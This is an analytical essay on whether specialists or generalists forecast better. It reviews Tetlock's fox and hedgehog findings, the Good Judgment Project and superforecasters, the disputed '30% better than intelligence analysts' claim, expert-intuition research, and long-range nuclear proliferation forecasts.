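Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes that experts thought were worth making, but none of the adjustments closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Some hedgehogs argued that the questions were too short-term and that history would eventually prove them right. That argument can't defend hedgehogs as a group, because their theories contradicted one another and only a few could be right about where the world was heading.

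### Did the finding hold in the Good Judgment Project?

Tetlock's original experts were professionals, many with public positions to defend, and they forecast years ahead. The Good Judgment Project tested volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree on questions that stayed open for 109 days on average. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, looked for what distinguished the accurate forecasters among 743 people who answered questions for two years. These were the correlations with accuracy, with the signs arranged so that a positive number means better forecasts:

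| | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Spending longer on each question | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Scoring well on a test of pattern recognition | 0.23 |
| Knowing more about world politics | 0.22 |
| Having had training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Being more of a fox | 0.09 |

The correlation for foxes is in the direction that Tetlock's earlier work would predict, but it is so weak that thinking style accounts for less than 1% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Mellers and colleagues report that it wasn't statistically significant, although a correlation of that size among 743 people would normally be significant at the 5% level.

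Actively open-minded thinking, a tendency to judge evidence without favoring one's existing beliefs, is close to what Tetlock meant by a fox. It was only a slightly better predictor of accuracy. In one analysis that also included intelligence, political knowledge, training and teamwork, it made no significant difference. In another, it had the smallest effect of the seven factors included.

This is a weak replication at best, but the test was also weaker than the original. The paper describes a single question with a five-point answer, but the scores it reports run from 1.9 to 6, so there is some doubt about what the team measured. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for participants, describes a scale of several statements with scores from 1 to 7, which the team probably used. The forecasters' scores were close together on that scale, with an average of 3.8 and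 a standard deviation of only about half a point, so there were few committed hedgehogs to compare with the foxes. With so little variation, thinking style could matter a lot and still show little correlation with accuracy.

The volunteers also had less reason to behave like hedgehogs. They answered questions about many regions, saw their scores regularly, and mostly had no published theory to protect. If hedgehogs do worst on long-range forecasts in their own fields, a contest with short-range questions on many topics is a poor test of the effect. The results are compatible with Tetlock's original finding, but they give little reason to think that a fox-hedgehog questionnaire can identify good forecasters in general.

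Effort has a much stronger link with accuracy, but the figure for updating needs careful interpretation because people who update often make some of their forecasts later, when they have more news. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast on a question, the link with updating disappeared, while the other links stayed strong. Frequent updating helps, then, but this doesn't show that frequent updaters judge the same evidence better. Tetlock measured how far his experts moved after a surprise, not how often they updated, and someone could revise a forecast every day and still move too little each time.

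Intelligence mattered less as the contest went on. Scores on the pattern test had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice made up for some of the difference in intelligence. All the factors together had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, which accounts for about 40% of the variation in accuracy between forecasters. The traits that a recruiter could measure in advance (intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness) had a combined correlation of only 0.31, which accounts for about 10%.

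The knowledge test covered world affairs in general, with questions such as whether Armenia and Azerbaijan had settled their border dispute. The correlation between test scores and accuracy shows that well-informed people forecast better, but not that specialists do.

### Training and noise

The project also randomly assigned some forecasters to take a short tutorial in probability. The tutorial taught them to start from how often similar events have happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence and the tendency to seek evidence for what they already believe. Because the assignment was random, we can be fairly sure that the training caused any difference in accuracy, which we can't say of open-mindedness or intelligence.

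Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared forecasts on yes-or-no questions 30 days before the answers were known. Training improved the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19 for people working alone, and from 0.18 to 0.16 for people in teams. These are useful gains for so little work, but they left both groups well behind superforecasters, who scored 0.08 in the same analysis. The questions asked whether the status quo would change, which happened about 19% of the time. A person who knew this rate in advance and always said 19% would have scored about 0.15, better than people working alone, with or without training.

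Satopää and colleagues sort the possible reasons why some forecasts are better than others into three kinds. They illustrate these with a game in which someone tosses two fair coins and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no other information, she should say 25%, which gives her an expected Brier score of 0.19.

- *Information* is knowledge that bears on the outcome. If she learns how the first coin landed, she says 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and her expected score improves to 0.125.
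- *Bias* is a consistent error in one direction. If she wrongly believes that the coins land heads 60% of the time, she always says 36%, and her score worsens slightly to 0.20.
- *Noise* is variation that has nothing to do with the outcome. If she sees a third, unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first, she also says 0% half the time and 50% half the time, but now her score is 0.25.

An observer who saw only the forecasts couldn't tell the informed forecaster from the noisy one, because both switch between 0% and 50%. Telling them apart requires knowing many outcomes. The statistical model compares forecasts with outcomes on real questions to estimate how far each group's forecasts lean in one direction, how far they vary with the outcomes, and how much variation is left over.

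Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise. This surprised the researchers, who had designed it to reduce bias. They suggest the training taught people to use numbers more consistently, for instance by making clear that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 while 90% means only 9 to 1.

Less noise also accounted for about half of the superforecasters' advantage over both trained teams and untrained individuals. Less bias was the second-largest contributor, and more information was the third. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters owe their advantage more to discipline than to unusually clever readings of the news, whereas earlier descriptions had emphasized their skill at spotting clues that others missed.

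The model counts overconfidence as noise, as well as carelessness, because a person who reacts to irrelevant facts will move too far from the base rate, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. Specialists had a similar problem in Tetlock's first study, where knowing more about a country may have led them to expect too much change. A specialist may know all about a quarrel between two generals, but like the third coin, it may not affect whether the government falls. The noise finding is therefore compatible with the one about foxes, and the two may partly describe the same fault. The researchers acknowledge that their noise term could include systematic errors that the model misses, though they tested this on simulated data and found it unlikely to explain the results.

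### How far can we trust the distinction?

Much of the evidence about style comes from what people said about themselves. For the statement with the most weight on Tetlock's scale, experts classify themselves as foxes or hedgehogs, and people don't always know which they are. Since the book came out, many people also know that foxes forecast better. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* describes its author taking the test with this knowledge, trying to correct for it, and coming out as a mild hedgehog. Others may be less honest, or may have learned to talk like foxes without changing how they think. The belief-revision results are better evidence because they depend on what experts did after they were wrong.

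It is also unclear whether being more fox-like always improves forecasts. Peter McCluskey raises this question in a review of the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, and CXO Advisory quotes Tetlock as saying that the best forecasters tend to be "moderate foxes". One of Tetlock's experiments shows how open-mindedness can lead to errors. He asked experts about the future of Quebec, first with a simple question and then with the possibilities broken into many detailed scenarios. The probabilities should add up to 100% either way, but for the detailed scenarios they averaged 158%, and 209% among foxes, who could see how almost anything might happen. When the foxes then had to bring their totals back to 100%, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs.

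Hedgehogs might still be worth listening to about rare, large changes, which foxes tend to rate as unlikely. Suppose one of twenty countries will have a revolution. A fox says 5% for each and scores 0.0475. A hedgehog says 60% for four countries, including the right one, and 0% for the other sixteen. She scores 0.062, which is worse. But she has cut the list from twenty to four, and anyone who read her 60% as 25% would score 0.0375, which is better than the fox's score.

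The example depends on the hedgehog having picked the right four. Tetlock's hedgehogs had worse discrimination than his foxes, so on average their warnings didn't contain hidden information of this kind. They can seem to, because hedgehogs hold so many different theories that after any upheaval one of them can claim to have predicted it. To judge a particular hedgehog's warnings, we need to know her false alarms as well as her hits.

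A safer way to use hedgehogs' forecasts is to average them, provided that the hedgehogs don't all hold the same theory. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. This fits a later finding by the team that developed the noise model, that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*).

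## Did later tournaments show generalists beating specialists?

Tetlock's first study mostly compared professionals with one another. In the forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, talented amateurs known as superforecasters did very well. The tournament also led to the claim that they forecast 30% better than intelligence analysts who can read secret reports, but the data behind that figure don't compare the two groups. Very few other studies compare good generalist forecasters with specialists.

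### The tournament

IARPA funded five teams from universities and industry to compete to find better ways to collect and combine forecasts, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers. Some forecast alone, some discussed the questions in teams, and others traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar sells for 60 cents, the market's forecast is 60%.

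The project was 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of it. (In forecasting research, "30% more accurate" usually means a Brier score that is 30% lower.) Tetlock has said that, roughly, ordinary teams scored 10% better than the crowd average, prediction markets 20% better than ordinary teams, and superforecaster teams 15% to 30% better than the markets. Together these figures imply that the superforecaster teams' Brier scores were 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's.

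The project put each year's new superforecasters together in teams. Mellers and her co-authors wrote in 2017 that the superforecasters became more accurate the following year. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores would have fallen back towards the average, so the improvement suggests that at least part of their success was skill. Working with other very good forecasters probably helped too.

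Superforecasters also stayed accurate much further ahead than regular forecasters. In a 2015 paper described in a September 2026 Hindustan Times article, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters couldn't have closed this gap just by correcting their overconfidence, because less extreme probabilities wouldn't have helped them tell the two kinds of event apart. But 300 days is far short of the five years that Tetlock's experts sometimes forecast ahead, and the comparison is with other volunteers, not with specialists.

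Finding people this good takes thousands of forecasters and hundreds of questions over several years, as Atanasov and colleagues point out in *Crowd Prediction Systems*. The tournament ran such a search among volunteers from the public, but nobody has run one on that scale among the specialists in any field. Most comparisons are therefore between superforecasters selected for accuracy and specialists selected for their qualifications.

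### Combining the forecasts

The project also tried many ways of combining thousands of individual forecasts. Its most accurate method in the third year was an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which averaged people's most recent forecasts, giving more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then extremized the average, moving it closer to 0% or 100%.

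As a simplified example, suppose three forecasters say 60%, 70% and 80%, or odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1. The third has the best record, so her forecast counts double. The weighted geometric mean of the odds is about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If results on earlier questions suggest that averages like this are too cautious, the algorithm might raise the odds to the power of 1.5, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%, higher than any of the three individual forecasts.

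None of this required the forecasters to be generalists. The algorithm gave extra weight to expertise, so its success is hardly evidence that expertise is useless.

### Where the 30% figure came from

On 1 November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that, according to a participant in the project, the top forecasters had "performed about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence community analysts" who had access to intercepts and other secret data. Christian Ruhl, who has co-written a white paper on forecasting for governments, later said that someone had leaked the results to Ignatius and that the intelligence agencies never denied them.

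People who repeat the claim often cite an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who managed the IARPA program, and his colleagues. That paper can't have been Ignatius's source. It covers questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out, fewer than 20% of them had closed when the column appeared. They suggest Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but say they don't know.

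In 2017, Mellers and her co-authors wrote that Goldstein's team had found superforecasters to be roughly 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts on the same questions. This was a mistake that others repeated, because the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. Good Judgment's website had similar wording until 2022, when *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research, started an argument about the claim. Leech and Yagudin set out to correct the popular version, but their first draft also attributed Goldstein's winning forecasts to superforecasters. They changed it after a reader objected and Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no such pool.

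### What the analysts' results show

The US intelligence agencies had their own internal prediction market, where analysts with access to classified information could trade. Goldstein's team compared it with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions. The market had an average daily Brier score of 0.23, and All Surveys Logit scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better. (These scores are probably on Brier's original scale, on which always saying 50% scores 0.5.)

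All Surveys Logit drew on thousands of regular forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters, so this is not a result about superforecasters. Correcting the label may not change much, however. The algorithm gave the most accurate people extra weight, and Leech and Yagudin argue that it must have been at least as accurate as the superforecasters. The bigger problem is that Goldstein's team compared a carefully tuned average with a market. Here is how the project's other results compared with the analysts' market, as Leech and Yagudin read the paper:

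| Good Judgment Project forecasts | Compared with the analysts' market |
|---|---|
| All Surveys Logit | 34.7% better |
| The project's own prediction market | About the same |
| Plain average of the forecasters | Notably worse |
| Superforecasters alone | Not tested |

So volunteers from the same project did notably worse than the analysts or a third better, depending on how their forecasts were combined. When both groups used a market, neither did much better than the other. Leech and Yagudin think the analysts would have closed some of the gap if someone had run their forecasts through the same kind of algorithm. This seems likely, but nobody has tested it.

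Markets can miss much of what their participants know if few people trade. Both markets used an automated trader, which always offers a price and rewards people for moving it towards the right answer. Under its rule, someone who correctly moves the price from 50% to 80% can expect to earn more than eleven times as much as someone who correctly moves it from 90% to 95%. In a market with many traders, somebody will probably make the smaller correction anyway. But a busy analyst has little reason to make it, and according to Ruhl's white paper, secrecy rules severely limit who else can trade in a classified market.

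The scoring may also have favored the volunteers. Goldstein's team averaged each question's Brier scores over the days it was open, and many questions closed early if the event happened. Suppose a question is due to run for 100 days, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of a coup on day 10 and no chance of one on any other day. Her forecast on each of the first ten days will make up a tenth of her score if the coup happens, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. She therefore gets the best expected score by forecasting 53%, although she believes the chance is 10%. The project rewarded its survey forecasters by this measure, which gave them an incentive to exaggerate that traders in the two markets didn't have, though nobody knows how many of the volunteers noticed it.

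Choosing All Surveys Logit after seeing the results probably added little to its lead. Goldstein's team picked it after comparing about twenty methods on the same questions, so part of the lead might have been luck, but the team replied that several other methods were within 2% of it.

### Would superforecasters have beaten the analysts?

Good Judgment argues indirectly that superforecasters would beat the analysts. In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters had their own prediction market, and the company's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between it and All Surveys Logit. A year earlier, All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7%. Combining the two results, a market of superforecasters might have beaten a market of analysts by about a third. Tetlock's figures support the same conclusion, since he has said that superforecasters beat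 the project's own market by about as much as the project's best forecasts beat the analysts'.

This is reasonable evidence, though the argument combines results from different questions in different years, and finding no significant difference between two methods doesn't prove they are equally good. The evidence is also about crowds, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

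Even if a market of superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, that wouldn't show that generalists forecast better than specialists. The superforecasters were the best 2% of thousands of volunteers, while the analysts were whoever in the agencies chose to take part. The agencies could have picked their own best 2%. A win would have been a good reason to select forecasters by past accuracy, whether or not they were specialists.

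It is also unclear how many of the analysts were forecasting as specialists. The questions covered many countries and subjects, so an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa might, in Ruhl's example, try to forecast the price of the ruble. Analysts could choose their questions and may have stayed within their own fields. But they may also have treated the market as a game or a break from work and tried questions they knew little about, which would make them dilettantes in Tetlock's terms.

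Secret information may have helped the analysts less than outsiders would expect, or even misled them. Ruhl cites experiments in which people gave information more weight because it was secret. An analyst who reads an intercepted message about a planned coup may make a forecast too far from the base rate, much as Tetlock's specialists did when they knew a detailed story about a country.

The comparison between the two markets is still impressive after all these corrections. Volunteers who mostly relied on public information did about as well as professional analysts who could also see classified reports. This doesn't show that the volunteers were better, but it fits Tetlock's earlier finding that additional knowledge soon brings diminishing returns.

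Analysts mostly write reports, which might have made a fairer comparison than a market they used in their spare moments, but in reports they write "likely" more often than "70%". Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked readers to translate the forecasts in 41 reports into probabilities, and compared these with the prices in the analysts' market. Leech and Yagudin report an objection by the psychologist David Mandel, who noticed that readers who were good forecasters themselves also produced much better scores for the reports. The average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader, and the correlation between the readers' own scores and the scores of their translations was 0.98. If Mandel is right, the method measures the readers' skill as well as the analysts', and it can't show how the analysts would have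 done if they had stated their own probabilities.

### Studies with specialists in them

Leech and Yagudin looked for every study that compared forecasters with specialists, including studies of disease, Hollywood films and the US Supreme Court. They are 99% confident that good forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that such forecasters beat simple statistical models. The first claim is close to trivial, as they admit, because people who enter forecasting tournaments follow the news more closely and put in more effort than most people.

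Later tournaments provide much weaker evidence that forecasters beat specialists. In some studies, the specialists had goals besides accuracy. Others had too few specialists to produce a good average, which gave a large crowd of forecasters an advantage unrelated to what its members knew. Some studies also lacked a good standard of comparison. For example, the Supreme Court has historically reversed about 70% of the decisions it reviews, and about 80% in the 2008 term, so a group that predicts most of its decisions correctly might know only the base rate.

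Another study collected 152 forecasts from the analysts' market, individual intelligence experts and InTrade, a commercial prediction market. InTrade's average score was so good that, if its prices were well calibrated, a typical price must have been below 4% or above 96%. Leech and Yagudin suspect that many of the questions were easy or that InTrade was lucky.

The best evidence they found was about disease. In the study they rate most highly, trained forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one comparison, an unpublished extension of a 2021 study by Sell and colleagues, tested a crowd of forecasters against a crowd of specialists. The forecasters were about 3% more accurate. If the specialists had scored 0.200, the forecasters would have scored 0.194 (lower is better).

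This lead is very small. The Good Judgment Project's tutorial in probability improved people's scores by about 10%, so an afternoon's training might be more than enough for health professionals to catch up. Leech and Yagudin similarly suggest, with only 33% confidence, that becoming a top forecaster may not be very hard, and that specialists who learn the basics and forecast regularly may do as well as the best generalists. Their review took about two weeks of one person's work, and they describe most of their conclusions as quite uncertain.

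In two later tournaments, social scientists predicted changes in society. In the second, 120 teams made 546 forecasts. On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as predicting the historical mean, or than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. This may well count against specialists, although combining the public's forecasts would have cancelled out some of their errors. But scientists with expertise in the subject they were forecasting were more accurate than those without it, which gives some support to specialist knowledge. Neither tournament included superforecasters to compare with the specialists.

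### Using both

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Leech and Yagudin that most of the research they cited didn't include superforecasters, so it was hard to draw conclusions from it. He also thought that asking which group is better was the wrong approach, and that people should combine superforecasters with experts as much as possible.

The arithmetic of averages supports him when the two groups are about equally accurate. Suppose specialists have a Brier score of 0.155 and superforecasters 0.150, a gap of about 3%, and that their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging two forecasts that far apart improves on their mean score by 0.01, so the combined forecast scores 0.1425. That is better than either group's score, and the improvement over the superforecasters is larger than their lead over the specialists. If one group were much less accurate, an equally weighted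 average would score worse than the better group alone, so this argument for combining them depends on evidence that both groups are good.

Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), who studied why the intelligence agencies made so little use of their market, also regard crowd forecasts as a complement to ordinary analysis, not a replacement for it. Ruhl suggests using forecasting platforms to find out which experts are worth listening to. He thinks a person's record on a platform is a more reliable guide than a PhD. On this view, generalists and specialists should forecast the same questions, and the specialists who do well would have both a good record and deep knowledge of the subject.

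### AI forecasting systems

By 2026, AI systems that search the news and estimate probabilities could forecast almost as well as skilled humans on general questions. In a summer contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The margin was far from statistically significant, and in the second quarter of 2025 it had been about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a stronger claim in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that the AI systems may be copying prediction-market prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark,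 found that none of its 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. The Metaculus contest is better evidence on this point, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems. Since these systems are not career specialists, their results suggest that broad reading and careful use of probabilities are enough to forecast well on many questions that close within a few months. But neither comparison included specialists in the subject of each question, and the systems learned much of what they know from text that specialists wrote. Their success is therefore evidence that a forecaster can do well without years of work in a field, though she may still need the knowledge that such work produces.

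## When does specialist knowledge improve a forecast?

The value of specialist knowledge depends on the subject. Chess masters find better moves than people who have only read about chess, and astronomers predict eclipses better than laypeople. But in Tetlock's first study, specialists forecast about as well as dilettantes, and in the best study of disease forecasts, health professionals did about as well as trained forecasters. Psychologists have learned a good deal about what makes the difference.

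### Regularity and feedback

Daniel Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein started with opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would unfold, and acted on it if they saw no problem. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he understood each of them and could tell how they would do in combat, but results from the training school indicated that his assessments were almost worthless.

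In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition is a kind of recognition. A nurse on a ward for newborns can sometimes see that a baby has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive. She may be unable to explain how, but she recognizes the signs because she has seen many sick babies.

This kind of skill requires an environment regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes, and a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Stock picking lacks that regularity, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would have moved. An early twentieth-century doctor got misleading feedback on his intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He was usually right, because he checked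 by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets pay in the long run.

Kahneman and Klein draw on a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted occupations by how well experienced people perform:

| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
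| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Many of the specialists who perform well judge things that stay the same during the assessment, such as soil, grain and photographs, while most of those who perform poorly have to predict what people will do.

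Kahneman and Klein think that most professions include some tasks that experts judge well and others that they judge poorly. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on her short-term judgments about a conflict, but feedback on her long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. Her success with the short-term judgments can make her overconfident about the long-term ones, and she can't detect this by introspection, because wrong intuitions feel much the same as right ones.

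### Knowing more without predicting better

Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson's *The Process-Performance Paradox in Expert Judgment* (1991) reviewed research on experts such as doctors and clinical psychologists. The experts knew far more than novices and reasoned in more sophisticated ways, searching more selectively for facts and interpreting one fact in the light of another. But their predictions were often little better than those of novices with some training, and usually worse than those of a simple formula.

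Part of the explanation is that complicated rules are hard to learn from experience. Suppose a psychiatrist believes that drinking predicts violence only in patients who live alone and have recently lost a job. She will meet few such patients and find out what happened to even fewer, so if the belief is false, she could hold it for her whole career without finding out. A formula that just adds up the warning signs will miss any true rules of this kind, but it will also avoid the false ones.

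Experts are also inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to each clinician's answers to estimate how much weight the clinician gave to each part of the test. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula contained no knowledge that its clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, which the clinician did not. Satopää and colleagues call this inconsistency "noise".

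A later review covered 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with formulas and other mechanical methods, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did equally well in 65. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas win mainly where the signs that predict an outcome are weak, and that people usually find strong signs if they get enough practice and rapid feedback. They don't conclude that the clinicians were incompetent. Generalists would be inconsistent too, so these results support using formulas where they exist, but not replacing specialists with generalists.

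Kahneman and Klein agreed that long-term political forecasting is impossible. They asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They also cited Tetlock's first study, but few of its forecasts were about events that far ahead.

### Forecasts for 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked a few people for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, and he and his colleagues published the results in 2023. Such evidence is rare. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, earlier long-range exercises are difficult to learn much from, partly because the forecasts were often too vague to score.

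In both years, the forecasters considered 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries that had a weapons program, had abandoned one, or could plausibly start one. One entry covered terrorist groups. The forecasters estimated how likely each was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to back the declaration with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede from a particular country or a particular border would move. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives a long-range forecaster some chance of success.

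Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 participants counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation because they said a good portion of their career had involved studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. The 1997 participants rated how true this statement was of them on a five-point scale, with instructions to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or other analysis on the topic. Eleven chose 4 or 5. Nine qualified in a similar way as specialists in borders and secession.

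The paper calls everyone else a generalist, but these people were also highly educated, and on nuclear questions they could include specialists in borders. Many were probably closer to Tetlock's dilettantes than to ordinary well-informed people.

India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Over both years' questions, 5 of the 42 possible changes in nuclear status happened within 25 years, or 12%. For borders it was 9 out of 40, or 23%. The Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts were:

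| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always predicting the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Specialists and generalists both beat even the true base rates on proliferation and borders, but only the proliferation specialists did better than the generalists. Their average score across all three time ranges was 0.034, 40% lower than the generalists' 0.057 (lower is better). Nearly all of this advantage came from discrimination. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists' resolution was 0.046, twice the generalists' 0.023. On borders, the specialists scored slightly worse than the generalists (0.097 against 0.092), a difference that could easily be chance.

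*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, also reports the area under the curve. In the nuclear case, this is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast for a country that went nuclear is higher than a randomly chosen forecast for a country that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. At 25 years, the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89, so the specialists put about 3 pairs in 100 in the wrong order and the generalists about 11. The specialists' score had barely fallen from 0.98 at five years, while the generalists' had fallen from 0.93. Both groups were less accurate on borders, where the figure fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25.

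These results suggest that long-range political forecasting is sometimes possible, even without quick feedback. Three new nuclear powers in 34 years are far too few to learn from by trial and error. Kahneman and Klein's conditions, which include quick feedback, apply to intuition, but a forecaster can also reason from knowledge that others have tested. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without practice because she has a good theory of how the moon moves. Proliferation specialists had no theory that good, but they knew what a bomb requires, and they could study why countries such as Sweden and Brazil had given up their programs.

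### Do specialists in a danger exaggerate it?

People who make a career of studying a danger have a reason to exaggerate it, since their work seems more important if the danger is great. Critics of AI risk researchers often raise this suspicion. Tetlock and colleagues expected to find that false alarms reduced the specialists' advantage. They didn't. These are the average forecasts for 25 years ahead, combining 1988 and 1997:

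| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| India (went nuclear) | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea (went nuclear) | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan (went nuclear) | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% |
| Germany | 6% | 5% |
| Japan | 5% | 10% |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% |
| Egypt | 4% | 8% |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% |
| Average of 12 others | 4% | 8% |

Specialists gave higher probabilities than generalists did to the three countries that went nuclear, and lower ones to most of the rest. The exceptions were Germany, where the gap was one point, and Iran. Iran had not tested a weapon by 2022, so the specialists' forecast of 52% hurt their score more than the generalists' 46% hurt theirs. The specialists' forecast was probably still reasonable. When the researchers asked colleagues which other outcomes had been moderately plausible, Iran was the only one that came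 up.

Over all three time ranges, generalists overestimated the probability that nuclear weapons would spread by an average of 3 percentage points, and specialists by 1. When specialists gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

Specialists gave probabilities above 50% more often than generalists did, in about 8% of their forecasts against 5%, although the figures above might make them seem slower to warn. This didn't hurt them, because they were more likely to warn when a country did go nuclear and about equally likely to raise a false alarm. Excluding forecasts of exactly 50%, the paper's counts show that specialists went above 50% in 74% of cases where a country went nuclear within the forecast period, compared with 41% for generalists. Where a country didn't, the rates were 1.9% for specialists and 2.2% for generalists.

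Good warnings about rare events can still be wrong more often than right. According to the reply, a government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would catch 82% of the cases in which the event happened, but would also act in 4% of the cases in which it didn't. Because there were about 25 times as many cases without the event, the rule would have produced roughly 9 correct warnings and 11 false ones in this study.

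The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation specialists gave lower estimates than generalists for the next ten years (5% versus 13%) and the next 25 years (11% versus 18%), but almost the same estimate for the next hundred years (40% versus 42%).

The specialists scored better on nuclear war up to 2022 because there wasn't one, but this is weak evidence that they understood the risk better. On average, they gave 25 years without a nuclear attack an 89% chance, while the generalists gave it 82%. That outcome was therefore only about 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the true risk could have been 5% a year. There would then still have been a 28% chance of no attack in 25 years. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than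 the generalists.

Border specialists didn't exaggerate either. On average their forecasts were 3 points too low, and the generalists' were 2 points too low. But everyone in the study answered anonymously and had little to gain by exaggerating. A specialist talking to a newspaper or applying for a grant has more to gain, and we can't infer from these results whether she would exaggerate.

### Why nuclear weapons and not borders?

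Three political scientists offered explanations in the same journal. According to Tetlock and colleagues, Daniel Treisman's *What is predictable?* (2024) emphasizes causal regularity, the extent to which the same few causes produce an outcome from case to case. He thinks specialists have the greatest advantage when regularity is moderate, because even non-specialists get the answer right when the causes are very regular, and nobody does when they are very irregular.

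Nuclear proliferation plausibly falls in the middle. Any country that wants a bomb needs fissile material, engineers, money and a government willing to accept sanctions. A person who learns this from one country can apply it to another. Borders change for more varied reasons. The causes of Sudan's division have little to do with those of the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan.

The definition of a specialist may also have put the border specialists at a disadvantage. Tetlock and colleagues remark that few people claim expertise on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain all at once. Someone who had written about one or two of these conflicts counted as a border specialist but was close to a dilettante on most of the 40 questions. A better test would compare each specialist's forecasts for the countries she knew with everyone else's forecasts for the same countries.

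Treisman has also studied how economic development leads to democracy, and finds that its effect is easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. Accuracy therefore doesn't always fall as the forecast period gets longer. But he applied the idea of causal regularity to these forecasts after seeing the results. To test it properly, researchers would have to rate the regularity of several subjects first and then see in which ones specialists forecast better.

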